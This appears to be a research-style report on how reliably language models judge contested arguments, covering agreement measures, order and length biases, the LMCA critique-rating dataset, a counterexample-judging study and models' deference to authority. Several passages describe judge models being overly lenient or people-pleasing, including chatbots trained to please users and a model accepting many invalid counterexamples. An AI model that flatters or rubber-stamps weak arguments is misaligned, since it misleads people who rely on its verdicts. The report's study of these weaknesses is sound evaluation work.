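# How reliably language models judge contested technical arguments

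## What is a language model asked to do when it judges an argument, and how is its reliability measured?

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to write more text, and people now use such programs to judge other people's reasoning. The practice started with chatbot developers, who wanted to know which of two answers was better. Human raters were slow and expensive, while a strong model could read both answers and pick one in seconds. The practice has since spread to essays, proofs and research papers. The AAAI conference, one of the large meetings in AI research, used an AI review system alongside its human referees for 2026, with mixed results, as Feuer, Tseng and colleagues noted in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025). A model used this way is called a judge model, and its output is called a verdict.

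### Four forms of verdict

The following dispute is short enough to give to a language model in a single prompt. Many philosophers hold that purely factual premises can never establish what anyone ought to do. Someone offers this counterexample: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true; so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Both premises look factual, since the first is about Dahlia's opinion and the second is about her accuracy. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Another objects to the second premise, because calling all her beliefs true means claiming, among other things, that we ought to do whatever she thinks we ought to do.

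The example comes from *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 951 critiques (texts that try to refute or weaken a stated position) with expert ratings. A user could ask a model to score how good the objection to the opinion premise is, from 0 to 1. Three of the raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05, since anyone can report Dahlia's opinion about Bertie's duties without thinking that he has any. They gave the other objection 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, gave the objection to the opinion premise 0.9. The user could also ask the model to choose the better of the two objections (a pairwise choice), to rank them if there were more than two, or to accept or reject the counterexample.

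Asking a judge to pick the better of two objections can hide errors that scoring each one would reveal. A judge that scores a bad objection 0.9 and a good one 1.0 has badly overrated the bad one, but a pairwise comparison would count its judgment as correct. A pairwise choice also doesn't show whether either objection is any good.

Rankings can also hide a judge's inconsistency. Benchmarks often rank items with the Elo formula from chess, which turns many pairwise choices into one strength score per item. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the formula still produces a consistent order. Feuer and colleagues had four judge models rate chatbot answers on five criteria and then give an overall verdict. The criterion ratings left 26% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's overall verdicts unexplained, and around 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning switched off. After conversion to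 Elo, the criterion scores explained almost all of the variation in the overall scores. All four judges are now old or small, but Elo would hide a newer judge's noise in the same way.

### What a verdict can be checked against

Machines can check the answers to some disputes. If two people disagree about what a program returns, they can run it, and a formal proof checker can verify every inference of a proof written in a formal language. Such disputes are "contested" only in the sense that people disagree, and they can find out who made a mistake without having to trust anyone.

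Most technical arguments, such as a proof in prose or a claimed flaw in a paper, are right or wrong, but a competent person has to read them to tell which. In this report, a contested point is one on which good readers may disagree at first but usually agree once someone points to the relevant line. A model's reliability on these points is measured against expert judgment, so the measurement is only as accurate as the experts are.

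Another kind of contested question is what Cooper and colleagues call a conceptual question, such as whether humans have free will. Nobody has access to the correct answer or an agreed method for finding it, but arguments can still make progress. Because these questions will remain contested for the foreseeable future, experts rate the strength of the arguments, not the truth of the conclusions. There is some evidence that this works. In one case, raters held opposite views on whether a critique's conclusion was true but, after discussion, still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Raters cannot always separate the two, though. Cooper and colleagues concede that if a position rests openly on the claim that God exists and the critique simply denies it, anyone rating the critique has to take a side.

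Much of the published evidence about judge models measures how well they predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. This is a weaker standard than correctness. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, which records such preferences, and on JudgeBench, which labels the objectively correct answer. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench and second from last on JudgeBench. A judge's agreement with people's preferences is thus a poor guide to how it will handle a proof.

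### The measures

For accept/reject verdicts, accuracy is the share that match the standard. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between accepting an unsound argument and rejecting a sound one. The false acceptance rate measures the first mistake separately, as the share of unsound arguments that the judge accepts. A judge that accepts 15 of 20 broken proofs has a false acceptance rate of 75%, regardless of how it judges sound proofs.

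If the task is to find errors, reliability is usually measured by precision and recall. Suppose a paper has 8 real errors and the model reports 10 errors, of which experts confirm 4. Precision is 4 out of 10, recall is 4 out of 8, and the other 6 reports are false alarms.

Mean absolute error is the average gap between the judge's scores and the expert's. If the expert gives two critiques 0.2 and 0.6 and the judge gives them 0.5 and 0.7, the gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, so the error is 0.2. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, regardless of their level. If the expert scores three critiques 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and the judge scores them 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, the scores correlate perfectly even though the mean absolute error is 0.4.

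Both measures can mislead. Cooper and colleagues found that only a few frontier models had a lower squared error on the overall score than a baseline that gives every critique the dataset's average score, a bit over 0.3, without reading it. To avoid penalizing a judge for scoring everything too high or too low, they also count how often it puts two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, and weight each mistake by the gap between the expert's scores. Reversing critiques the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 adds a penalty of 0.02, while reversing critiques scored 1 and 0 adds 1.

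Averaging scores before correlating them makes judge models look more consistent than they are on individual pieces of work. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) had three judge models score the work of 32 language models on 100 tasks. The judges correlated at 0.99 on which of the 32 were better overall, but at 0.72 on individual pieces of work. The lower figure is the relevant one for someone settling a single dispute, and even it measures only agreement among judge models, which may share a mistake.

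Raw agreement has a further defect, which is that some of it comes free. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Say a judge and an expert agree on 85% of arguments. If each accepts half of them, chance alone gives 50%, and kappa is 0.70. If each accepts 80%, chance gives 68% (0.8² + 0.2²), and the same 85% is a kappa of 0.53.

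Norman and colleagues report a gap between raw agreement and kappa for every judge they tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best judge on MT-Bench, matched the human choice 85% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51. Chance agreement explains only part of that gap. At the chance rate of about one third that they cite for three labels, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their raw figure also excludes pairs that humans called a tie, which probably explains much of the rest.

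Plain kappa treats every disagreement alike, which is too harsh for grades. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a grade that is off by one point counts as 1 and a grade that is off by seven points counts as 49. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7 out of 7, and the judge gives 1, 0, 6 and 7. Only two grades match, and plain kappa is 0.33, while quadratic weighted kappa is 0.98. The weighted figure is a fair summary if the question is roughly how good the proofs are. If the question is whether a proof holds, the one-point difference between 6 and 7 may be all that matters, and it barely lowers the weighted figure.

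### The expert ceiling

All of these numbers are based on comparing the judge's verdicts with labels, and experts disagree about labels. The rate at which independent experts agree with each other is called the expert ceiling. If two careful referees agree on 90% of proofs, a judge model that agrees with one of them 90% of the time is performing about as well as can be expected.

Cooper and colleagues measured reliability on 209 critiques that two of them had rated separately. On their main loss, a weighted average of the absolute differences between ratings, the second rater was 0.139 away from the main rater. GPT-5, the best model they tested, was 0.208 away. That score is hard to interpret without the human figure, which shows that GPT-5 was about 0.07 further from the main rater than a human colleague was.

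The ceiling depends partly on how carefully the raters work. They spent seven to eight hours in meetings discussing their differences on a subset of 52 critiques, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed. Emery Cooper's first ratings differed from the final group average by 0.123 on average. After she double-checked most of them, but before any discussion, the difference fell to 0.077. So a fair part of what looked like expert disagreement came from rating too quickly. Most of the large disputes ended with all raters within 0.3 of each other, but three did not.

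A judge model can also score higher than an individual expert when the standard is the average of several experts' ratings, because averaging removes each rater's occasional mistakes. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which GPT-4 matched the human consensus on chatbot answers more closely than individual raters did.

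### What a high accuracy can hide

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. Six models wrote the feedback, and human experts marked each of the roughly 6,000 pieces as valid or invalid. About 7.5% were invalid because they suggested something wrong or referred to code that the student had never written. The judges received the student's program and the test results along with the feedback.

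Most of the judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but typically under 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid pieces were missed by all 14 judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

Suppose a judge of arguments had rates of exactly 96% and 25%, and give it two batches of 100.

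| | 80 sound, 20 unsound | 20 sound, 80 unsound |
|---|---|---|
| Sound arguments accepted | 76.8 | 19.2 |
| Unsound arguments rejected | 5 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 39% |
| Share of "sound" verdicts that are right | 84% | 24% |
| Accuracy of accepting everything | 80% | 20% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.27 | 0.10 |

Both columns show the same judge, with the same false acceptance rate of 75%, and only the mix of arguments differs. In the left-hand batch, the judge's accuracy looks respectable and is two points higher than if it had accepted every argument. On the Singapore mix, where 7.5% of arguments are invalid, its accuracy would be slightly lower than if it had accepted everything, at 91% against 92.5%. Kappa reveals the problem in every case but still depends on the mix, as the bottom row shows.

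An accuracy figure is therefore hard to use without knowing the batch it was measured on, and a user with a dispute to settle seldom knows what kind of batch their own case comes from. People tend to ask for a referee when something already looks wrong, which would put them nearer the right-hand column. The two underlying rates are easier to apply to a new batch, provided they stay constant. Jain and colleagues call that a strong assumption, since subtler errors are presumably harder to catch. Their evidence comes from feedback on school programs by judge models released between 2023 and mid-2025. Newer judges reading philosophy or mathematics may have quite different rates, but the same arithmetic would apply.

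### Order, length and repetition

An argument's quality does not depend on whether it comes first or second. A cue is a feature of the presentation that does not affect the argument's content. The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when the only difference is a cue, the order of the items, or random variation between runs.

The order in which a language model sees two answers can change its verdict, but the effect is much smaller in the newest models. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured whichever answer came first on 21 of 29 questions. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) swapped the two answers to 439 questions and subtracted the flips that occur anyway when a model gets the same prompt twice. After this correction, the swap changed 37 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, but at most 6 for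 each of five models from 2026.

It is too early to call the problem solved. Norman and colleagues, whose judges include models from as late as April 2026, found a median flip rate of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on the harder JudgeBench, with built-in reasoning switched off in the models that had it. A model's bias can also vary widely between tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 leaned only slightly towards one position on MT-Bench, but on a set of text summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 cases in which its verdict depended on the order, and in 87% of them it chose whichever summary came second.

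A verdict that stays the same when the two answers swap places is more likely to be correct, but is still often wrong. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) reports that, for four judges on JudgeBench, stable verdicts were correct 60–69% of the time, against 47–51% for verdicts that flipped. The second range has to be near half because a judge that flips picks each answer once.

Older judges were known for preferring longer answers, but that bias has reversed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, but they did not alter the answers' length. Lukassen and colleagues padded answers on purpose, and all five of their 2026 language models turned against the better answer when it was padded, although the prompt told them to ignore length.

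Finally, a model can give different answers to the same question. When an identical prompt was sent again, those five models changed about 2% to 9% of their verdicts. Fixing the model version and setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero does not help much. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) still found flips on single items in both judges it tested. Because one verdict is only a sample, anyone who wants a stable one has to ask more than once. However, repeating the question in the same order does not remove the order effect. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself almost perfectly across repeated runs but had the largest position bias of all 21 judges.

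## How well do models rate critiques in disputes that have no agreed answer?

The largest body of evidence on this question comes from the dataset that supplied the Aunt Dahlia example, now called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). Cooper and colleagues built it on the assumption that people who can't agree on a conclusion can still agree on how much a particular objection weakens it.

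They illustrate this with utilitarianism, the view that the right action is whichever one does the most good overall. Suppose Alice defends it and Bob objects. Bob could bring up the trolley problem, where people's moral reactions seem to depend on more than consequences, or he could argue that the theory has problems when the amount of good is infinite. Nobody can establish whether Alice is right, but Bob's objections can still be compared. The trolley objection challenges a more central part of the theory, though it depends on intuitions that Alice may not share. The infinity objection is harder to dispute, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice said she was only talking about finite cases. An objection therefore has to be rated alongside the exact text it responds to.

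Cooper and colleagues admit that they have no theoretical proof that arguments are easier to rate than conclusions. Their evidence is that hardly any big philosophical debates have been settled, yet the two sides often agree on which arguments matter.

### The seven ratings

Raters give each critique seven scores between 0 and 1.

Centrality is how much weaker the position would be if the claims under attack were false. Suppose someone argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true and that either one would establish Z, so Z is 75% likely. A critique of X alone has a centrality of about one third, because the probability of Z drops from 75% to 50% if X is false.

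A critique's strength is how far it succeeds against the claims it attacks. A critique with a strength of 0.5 should leave a reader who was certain of those claims half as confident in them. Only reasons about the subject count, so if the position defends dualism (roughly, the view that the mind is not physical), a critique that only reports that most philosophers reject dualism has a strength of 0.

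Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the critique refutes. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25, and a reader who was fully convinced of the position should now be 75% convinced. Cooper and colleagues compare only the product across raters because the split between the two scores is often arbitrary. Suppose a critic correctly points out that approval voting, where people vote for as many candidates as they like, fails some criterion, but the criterion hardly matters. One rater may see a central attack that fails and give a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. Another may see a successful attack on a side issue and give a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1, which yields the same product of 0.1.

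The product of centrality and strength also doesn't fall when a critic adds a failed argument to a good one. If a critique refutes a claim with a centrality of 0.4, its strength is 1 and the product is 0.4. If the critic also attacks everything else and fails completely, centrality rises to 1 and strength falls to 0.4, so the product is still 0.4.

The other scores are simpler:

- Correctness is the share of the critique's statements that are true, including those that don't matter to its argument.
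- Clarity is how well a careful reader can pin down the meaning, so a dense but rigorous proof can still score 1.
- Dead weight is the share of the text that contributes nothing.
- Single issue records whether the critique sticks to one point.
- The overall score starts from strength times centrality, and the rater then adjusts it for things like insight, errors and padding. A perfect refutation buried in a rambling text full of mistakes might get only 0.5.

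If a position has several plausible readings, raters mainly judge a critique by the reading against which it is weakest. Otherwise a critic could score well by attacking the reading that is easiest to refute.

### Where the critiques and ratings came from

The 2025 version of the dataset has 442 positions on topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. The team adapted 168 of them from books and 108 from magazines, blogs and forums. Another 41 came from volunteers' philosophy coursework, and most of the rest were written by the team or by models.

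Models wrote about half of the 951 critiques. To find difficult ones, the team generated many, had its best judge models score them all, and looked for those on which the judges disagreed. It also took some that the judges had rated highly, rightly or wrongly, and made the final selection by hand. This probably makes LMCA's critiques harder for judge models than those they would meet in ordinary use.

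Apart from some early cases, raters couldn't see where a critique came from. They spent about 5 to 15 minutes on a short position and critique. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques, and five other people added 512 ratings between them.

### What Claude Opus 4 missed about Aunt Dahlia

The argument was that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, because Aunt Dahlia believes he ought to and all her beliefs are true. One critique was that the argument fails because the premise about Dahlia's belief already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 gave this critique 0.9 for strength and 1.0 for correctness. The three experts gave it 0, 0 and 0.10 for strength, and 0.20, 0 and 0 for correctness.

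Opus 4 correctly stated that the premise describes what someone believes. It then claimed that the premise makes a moral judgment because the belief is a moral one, and called this a well-known fallacy. But someone who thinks there are no moral duties can agree that Dahlia believes Bertie has one. The premise is factual because the word "ought" appears only in the description of Dahlia's opinion.

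All three experts gave a high strength rating of 1 to the critique that rejects the other premise, that all of Dahlia's beliefs are true. One of her beliefs is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, so the premise implies a moral duty even though it sounds like a factual report on her accuracy. Someone who denies all moral duties has to reject it as soon as they learn what Dahlia believes.

Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't bridge the gap between "is" and "ought", and the experts gave both a centrality of 1. A judge that checked only whether a critique had the right target and conclusion would therefore rate both highly. To tell them apart, it has to check whether each critique's stated reason is true.

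The size of the mistake can be calculated with the loss that Cooper and colleagues use to compare full sets of ratings. The gap in the overall score has a weight of 0.5 and the gap in strength times centrality a weight of 0.2. Correctness and clarity have 0.1 each, and dead weight and single issue 0.05 each. Against Emery Cooper's ratings, Opus 4 was off by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1.0 on correctness, and matched her on everything else:

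$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 1.0 = 0.73$$

The model's average loss over the dataset was 0.242, so this error was unusually large. Cooper and colleagues still describe it as a fairly typical kind of failure, in which the model reaches a verdict without much reasoning. Giving models a few rated examples first made them reason more thoroughly and prevented some but not all of these failures.

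### Scoring a judge on the order of critiques

The team's main ranking of models uses the weighted pairwise ranking error, the measure from the previous section that penalizes a judge for putting two critiques of the same position in the wrong order. For one position, let $r_i$ be the expert's overall score for critique $i$, $\hat r_i$ the model's score, and $N$ the number of pairs of critiques:

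$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{r_i > r_j} (r_i - r_j)\, e_{ij}, \qquad e_{ij} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \hat r_i > \hat r_j \\ \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{if } \hat r_i = \hat r_j \\ 1 & \text{if } \hat r_i < \hat r_j \end{cases}$$

Suppose the expert scores critiques A, B and C at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1, and the model scores them at 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6.

| Pair | Expert's gap | Model's order | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
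| A and B | 0.2 | Reversed | 0.2 |
| A and C | 0.8 | Tied | 0.4 |
| B and C | 0.6 | Correct | 0 |

The penalties add up to 0.6, and dividing by the three pairs gives an error of 0.20. Most of that comes from the tie between A and C, which the expert thought were very far apart. A judge that guessed would be penalized by half of each gap on average, for an error of about 0.27. A model's final error is its average over all positions.

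### What the 2025 ranking found

Cooper and colleagues ran this test on 856 pairs of critiques from 255 positions, with a simple prompt that gave no examples. These are some of the results:

| Judge model | Weighted ranking error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.080 |
| o3-pro | 0.083 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.099 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.115 |
| GPT-4o | 0.146 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.158 |
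| Random guessing | 0.173 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.173 |

Guessing would give an error of half the average gap between the expert's ratings, so that gap must be about 0.35. GPT-5's error of 0.080 is 23% of that, which means it got roughly a quarter of the comparisons wrong when each is weighted by its gap. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.02, so the order of the top few models is uncertain, but GPT-5 is clearly better than GPT-4o.

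Within each company, newer and larger models were generally better judges. This wasn't obvious beforehand, because companies train chatbots to please their users, which could make them worse at criticism, and safety training could make them reluctant to question widely accepted ideas.

Extended reasoning, where a model writes out a long chain of thought before answering, made little difference. Cooper and colleagues compared ten pairs of models with and without it. The reasoning version did better in six pairs, worse in three and equally well in one. The largest improvement was 0.015 and the largest decline 0.014, both within the margin of error. They suspect that companies train this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that the skill doesn't carry over to philosophy.

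The ten pairs don't include GPT-5 or o3-pro, the two best judges in the ranking, both of which are reasoning models. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well they would have done without reasoning, or whether later training has changed the result.

### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, August 2026) reports the most recent results. The index combines LMCA with two other tests into a single score from 0 (random guessing) to 100. LMCA, which by then had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, counts for 60% of the score.

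Another 20% of the index comes from ACCoRD, which tests whether a model's answers are logically consistent with each other. For example, if one copy of a model gives a probability for A and another copy gives a higher probability for A and B together, the model is inconsistent, because A and B can't be more likely than A alone. The index uses 567 of these consistency constraints, all checked by people.

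The last 20% of the index comes from DTBench, a set of 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone can predict the agent's choice or the agent interacts with near-copies of itself. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI benchmarks, notes that these questions have objectively correct answers. Another 130 questions are about a model's attitude on matters that decision theorists dispute, and don't count towards the index.

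As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). The estimated ceiling is about 91, because noise in the human ratings limits even an ideal judge to roughly 85 on LMCA, while 100 is attainable on the other two tests (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91). Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024.

The index is a poor guide to how well a model rates critiques, since two fifths of it measures other things. Claude Fable 5, for instance, already answers 98% of the DTBench questions correctly. The relevant figure is LMCA's own score, which Epoch AI defines as the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the average of the experts' overall ratings, times 100.

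Opus 5's index score implies that it scored at least 56 on LMCA. Perfect marks on the other two tests would contribute 40 points to the index, so LMCA must account for at least the remaining 33.6. Its actual LMCA score is higher, since even the best ACCoRD scores are well below 100. Cooper and colleagues say the best LMCA scores are still well below the ceiling of 85, and they loosely expect the test to start saturating around mid-2027.

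Two of the six people behind the index work at Anthropic, whose model leads it. The 2025 ranking also had an Anthropic researcher among its authors, but OpenAI's GPT-5 came first.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

All of these scores measure how closely a model's ratings match those of a small group of people, mostly one person. The 2025 ranking used only Emery Cooper's ratings, and in the 2026 version she rated all but 16 of the critiques. If she has idiosyncratic views about what makes a good argument, a model scores higher for sharing them.

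However, her colleagues, rating independently, came closer to her ratings than the best model did. The previous section gave the figures for Caspar Oesterheld, and others did similarly well. On 127 critiques, Alexander Kastner's average loss against her first ratings was 0.159, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5. On 103 critiques, Chi Nguyen's was 0.151, compared with 0.211 for GPT-5.

On the 52 critiques that several people rated and then discussed, the raters' initial scores differed from the final group average by 0.081 to 0.127, and GPT-5's differed by 0.169. This comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-5 because the average includes each rater's own scores. On the smaller set that all six people rated, GPT-5 was about level with the least accurate rater, with a difference of 0.153 compared with 0.149.

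The raters' agreement is good evidence that the ratings are not one person's whims, but weaker evidence that they are right, because the raters are not a random sample of philosophers. Four of them work together on this project, and people in the same research community may share blind spots, which would also produce agreement. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. They also report that their own intuitions, which tend to agree with their views on the conclusion, influenced their ratings of intuition pumps (examples designed to trigger a particular intuition).

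The disagreements that remained after discussion suggest where other philosophers might differ. In one example, the position was that the state should make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by relocating households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where and with whom they live, which planners should not override. The four raters' overall scores were 0.13, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.70. They couldn't agree on how far the critique was already accounted for, in the sense that anyone who would defend forced relocation must already know that it restricts people's choice and have decided that it's worth it. Raters with different politics might well have disagreed even more.

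A more serious problem is that a judge could do well without following the arguments. In the 2025 dataset, critiques by models were disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the team were almost always strong. Raters can often tell which is which, even when they can't see the source. A judge that gave 0.2 to everything that sounded like a chatbot and 0.6 to everything else would therefore produce scores that correlate with the experts' without assessing any arguments. Cooper and colleagues themselves suspect that such shortcuts would make a strong score fairly easy to get. One way to test for this would be to score judges separately on the critiques that models wrote, where this shortcut isn't available.

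Outside researchers could help with this, but they have to request access to the LMCA dataset. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) already includes LMCA in its tests of models trained to avoid risk, but that kind of use relies on the existing ratings. A second group of experts, from a different background, still needs to rate the same critiques.

### The Counterexample Game

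*The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) tests a narrower kind of critique, the counterexample to a definition. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice means paying back one's debts, and Socrates asks about a man who lends out a weapon, goes mad and wants it back. Philosophers still work this way. One proposes a definition, another looks for a case it gets wrong, and they repair the definition and start again. In the study, language models did this for 20 everyday concepts, such as friend, game and sandwich.

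The paper's two authors and three philosophy graduate students then judged whether 60 of the counterexamples, all written by Claude Opus 4.5, were valid, as did another copy of Opus 4.5. A counterexample counted as valid if the definition wrongly included or excluded the case. On average the humans accepted 32% of the counterexamples, while Opus accepted 60%.

Five raters each judged 60 items, giving 300 comparisons between a human verdict and Opus's. The two differed in 108 of them, and in 96 of those Opus accepted a counterexample that the human rejected. Together with the acceptance rates, these counts imply that Opus accepted about 88% of the counterexamples that individual raters accepted, but also about 47% of those they rejected.

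The usual agreement statistics would not have shown this. Cohen's kappa between Opus and the individual humans averaged 0.33, slightly higher than the 0.27 average between pairs of humans, so by that measure Opus looks like another human rater. The low agreement among humans also means that their ratings are an unreliable standard. For example, the raters disagreed about a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again". It is unclear whether she is accusing the child of doing something wrong, and three of the five raters accepted the case as a counterexample to a definition of accusing.

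Opus 4.5 was judging counterexamples written by copies of itself, so some of its leniency might be a preference for its own style of argument. This can't be tested because the sample contained no counterexamples by humans. Drucker and Mahowald also had people check only Opus 4.5's verdicts, and it is no longer the newest model.

Still, the result reveals a kind of error that LMCA's current score doesn't measure. The score is a correlation, so it doesn't drop when a judge rates every critique too high by the same amount. A model can therefore be good at telling which of several critiques is strongest but far too willing to say that a particular one succeeds. Opus 4.5 did badly on this second kind of judgment, which is what people need when they ask a model whether an objection refutes their argument.

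Accepting bad objections also does harm if the author then acts on them. In longer games between older models, definitions grew from 11 words to 95 over 50 rounds. Opus's ratings of their accuracy stopped improving after the second round, and by the end it rated only 9% of the counterexamples as valid. Opus was lenient in the human comparison, so the true share was probably even lower. Most of the later repairs presumably addressed problems that didn't exist.

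Opus did not accept every counterexample. One definition required neighbours to live in close proximity, and the counterexample was a rural family whose nearest neighbour is two miles away. Opus and all the humans rejected it because two miles can count as close in the countryside. But when a counterexample described children playing make-believe without fixed rules, four of the five humans said this isn't a game, while Opus insisted that it is, citing developmental psychologists, game theorists and ordinary usage. Ordinary usage is relevant to what a word means, but the four humans are ordinary users of the word too. Under LMCA's rubric, citing unnamed psychologists and game theorists would not have earned a critique any credit for strength.

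## Do models treat authority as evidence?

LMCA's rubric gives a critique no credit for citing authorities. But outside such a rubric, an expert's opinion is often good evidence, and a judge that gave it no weight would make more mistakes. We therefore need some idea of how much deference to authority is appropriate before asking how much models show.

### What an endorsement is worth

Suppose someone can't follow a proof and starts with even odds that it is sound. A specialist then endorses it. This specialist endorses 90% of the sound proofs she sees and 30% of the unsound ones. With $S$ for "the proof is sound" and $E$ for the endorsement, Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

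$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(\text{not } S \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(\text{not } S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid \text{not } S)}$$

Multiplying even odds by 0.9/0.3 gives 3 to 1, so the probability that the proof is sound rises from 50% to 75%. Someone who can't check the proof is justified in raising their confidence by that much.

Now suppose a reader who can follow the proof finds a step that fails, and that such readers report a fatal gap in 95% of unsound proofs and 1% of sound ones. Finding the gap puts the odds at 95 to 1 against the proof, or about a 1% probability that it is sound. The specialist's endorsement still triples the odds that the proof is sound, but that only raises the probability to 3%. If the reader's check were perfect, the endorsement would change nothing, because it is only evidence about whether the steps hold, and the reader would already know that one doesn't.

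A weak reader, by contrast, should side with the specialist. If such readers report a gap in 60% of unsound proofs and 30% of sound ones, finding a gap lowers the probability that the proof is sound to 33%, and the specialist's endorsement raises it to 60%. So how much a judge should defer depends on how well it can check the proof itself.

These calculations assume that the specialist and the reader make their mistakes independently. Her endorsement is weaker evidence if she only skimmed the proof, and stronger if she knows something that isn't on the page, such as how a laboratory collected its data. Her opinion can also support a theorem without supporting this proof of it.

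Scientists can't check most of science for themselves. Harry Collins, a sociologist who studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, and his colleagues have argued that even specialists need reputation to decide which papers to take seriously. Fringe physics has its own journals and conferences, and many of its papers have equations and references like any others. Physicists go largely by who wrote a paper and what people they trust think of it, rather than refuting each one, and they pick up much of this in conversation. Relying on testimony in this way is sensible for deciding what to read, but it is less useful to a referee who has already agreed to check a particular argument.

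### Wrong answers from professors and physicians

*Trust Me, I'm an Expert* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026) tested how much an endorser's rank affects models' answers. Eleven open models answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, law and medicine, first without an endorsement and then with a sentence in which someone endorsed one of the options. The endorser had one of four ranks, which in mathematics ranged from high-school student to professor, and the endorsed option was either right or wrong.

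Endorsements from higher ranks usually had more influence. Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, correctly answered 69.5% of the questions in one medical set without an endorsement. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Who endorsed an option | Option was right | Option was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Third-year medical student | +4.6 | −3.0 |
| Chief medical resident | +14.7 | −9.7 |
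| Board-certified physician | +28.6 | −37.9 |

Endorsement by a first-year student had almost no effect on the model's answers. When a physician endorsed a wrong option, the model's accuracy fell to 31.6%, and it kept its original answer on only 45% of the questions.

Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but some of it may be reasonable. The physician's endorsement lowered the model's score by 37.9 points when it was wrong and raised it by 28.6 when it was right. Deferring therefore raises the score on average if physicians are right more than 57% of the time (37.9 divided by 66.5). Real physicians probably do better than that on medical exams, and the model had no information showing that these endorsements were set up to mislead it.

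The mathematics results are even harder to interpret, because the models' accuracy without an endorsement was between 18% and 36%, and random guessing among five options would give 20%. A model that is close to guessing should defer to a professor. This may also explain why the models changed their answers most often in mathematics, which Mammen and colleagues found surprising in such an objective subject. Qwen-2.5-14B became 11 points more accurate when a professor endorsed a wrong answer, so the plain prompt probably understated what it could do.

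Mammen and colleagues also looked for the effect in the models' internal activity. They recorded this activity on factually correct answers written in the style of each rank, and took the average difference between the highest and lowest ranks as a direction representing expertise. Subtracting this direction while a model was answering made the model more accurate under misleading endorsements, and adding it made the model rely more on low-ranking endorsers. This is decent evidence that the models represent expertise internally and use it. However, the reported gains are only for wrong endorsements, and a model that gives less weight to expertise should also benefit less when experts are right.

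To find undue deference with this design, one would have to select questions that a model always answers correctly and test whether a professor can still change its answer. The 11 models are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

### Authority in a discussion between models

Some systems have several models discuss a verdict and call one of them an expert or a judge. In *Belief in Authority*, Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model spend 12 turns debating which of two texts was better. The first copy had the role "General Public" and the second had one of nine authoritative roles, such as Expert, Leader or Judge. They tested GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 on 140 pairs of texts.

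The General Public copy usually moved towards the other copy's opinion. With DeepSeek R1, the General Public and Expert copies agreed on 82.5% of one set of texts at the start and 95% by the eighth turn. But the Expert may have had good arguments, so Choi and colleagues took discussions between two General Public copies and changed only the second copy's label.

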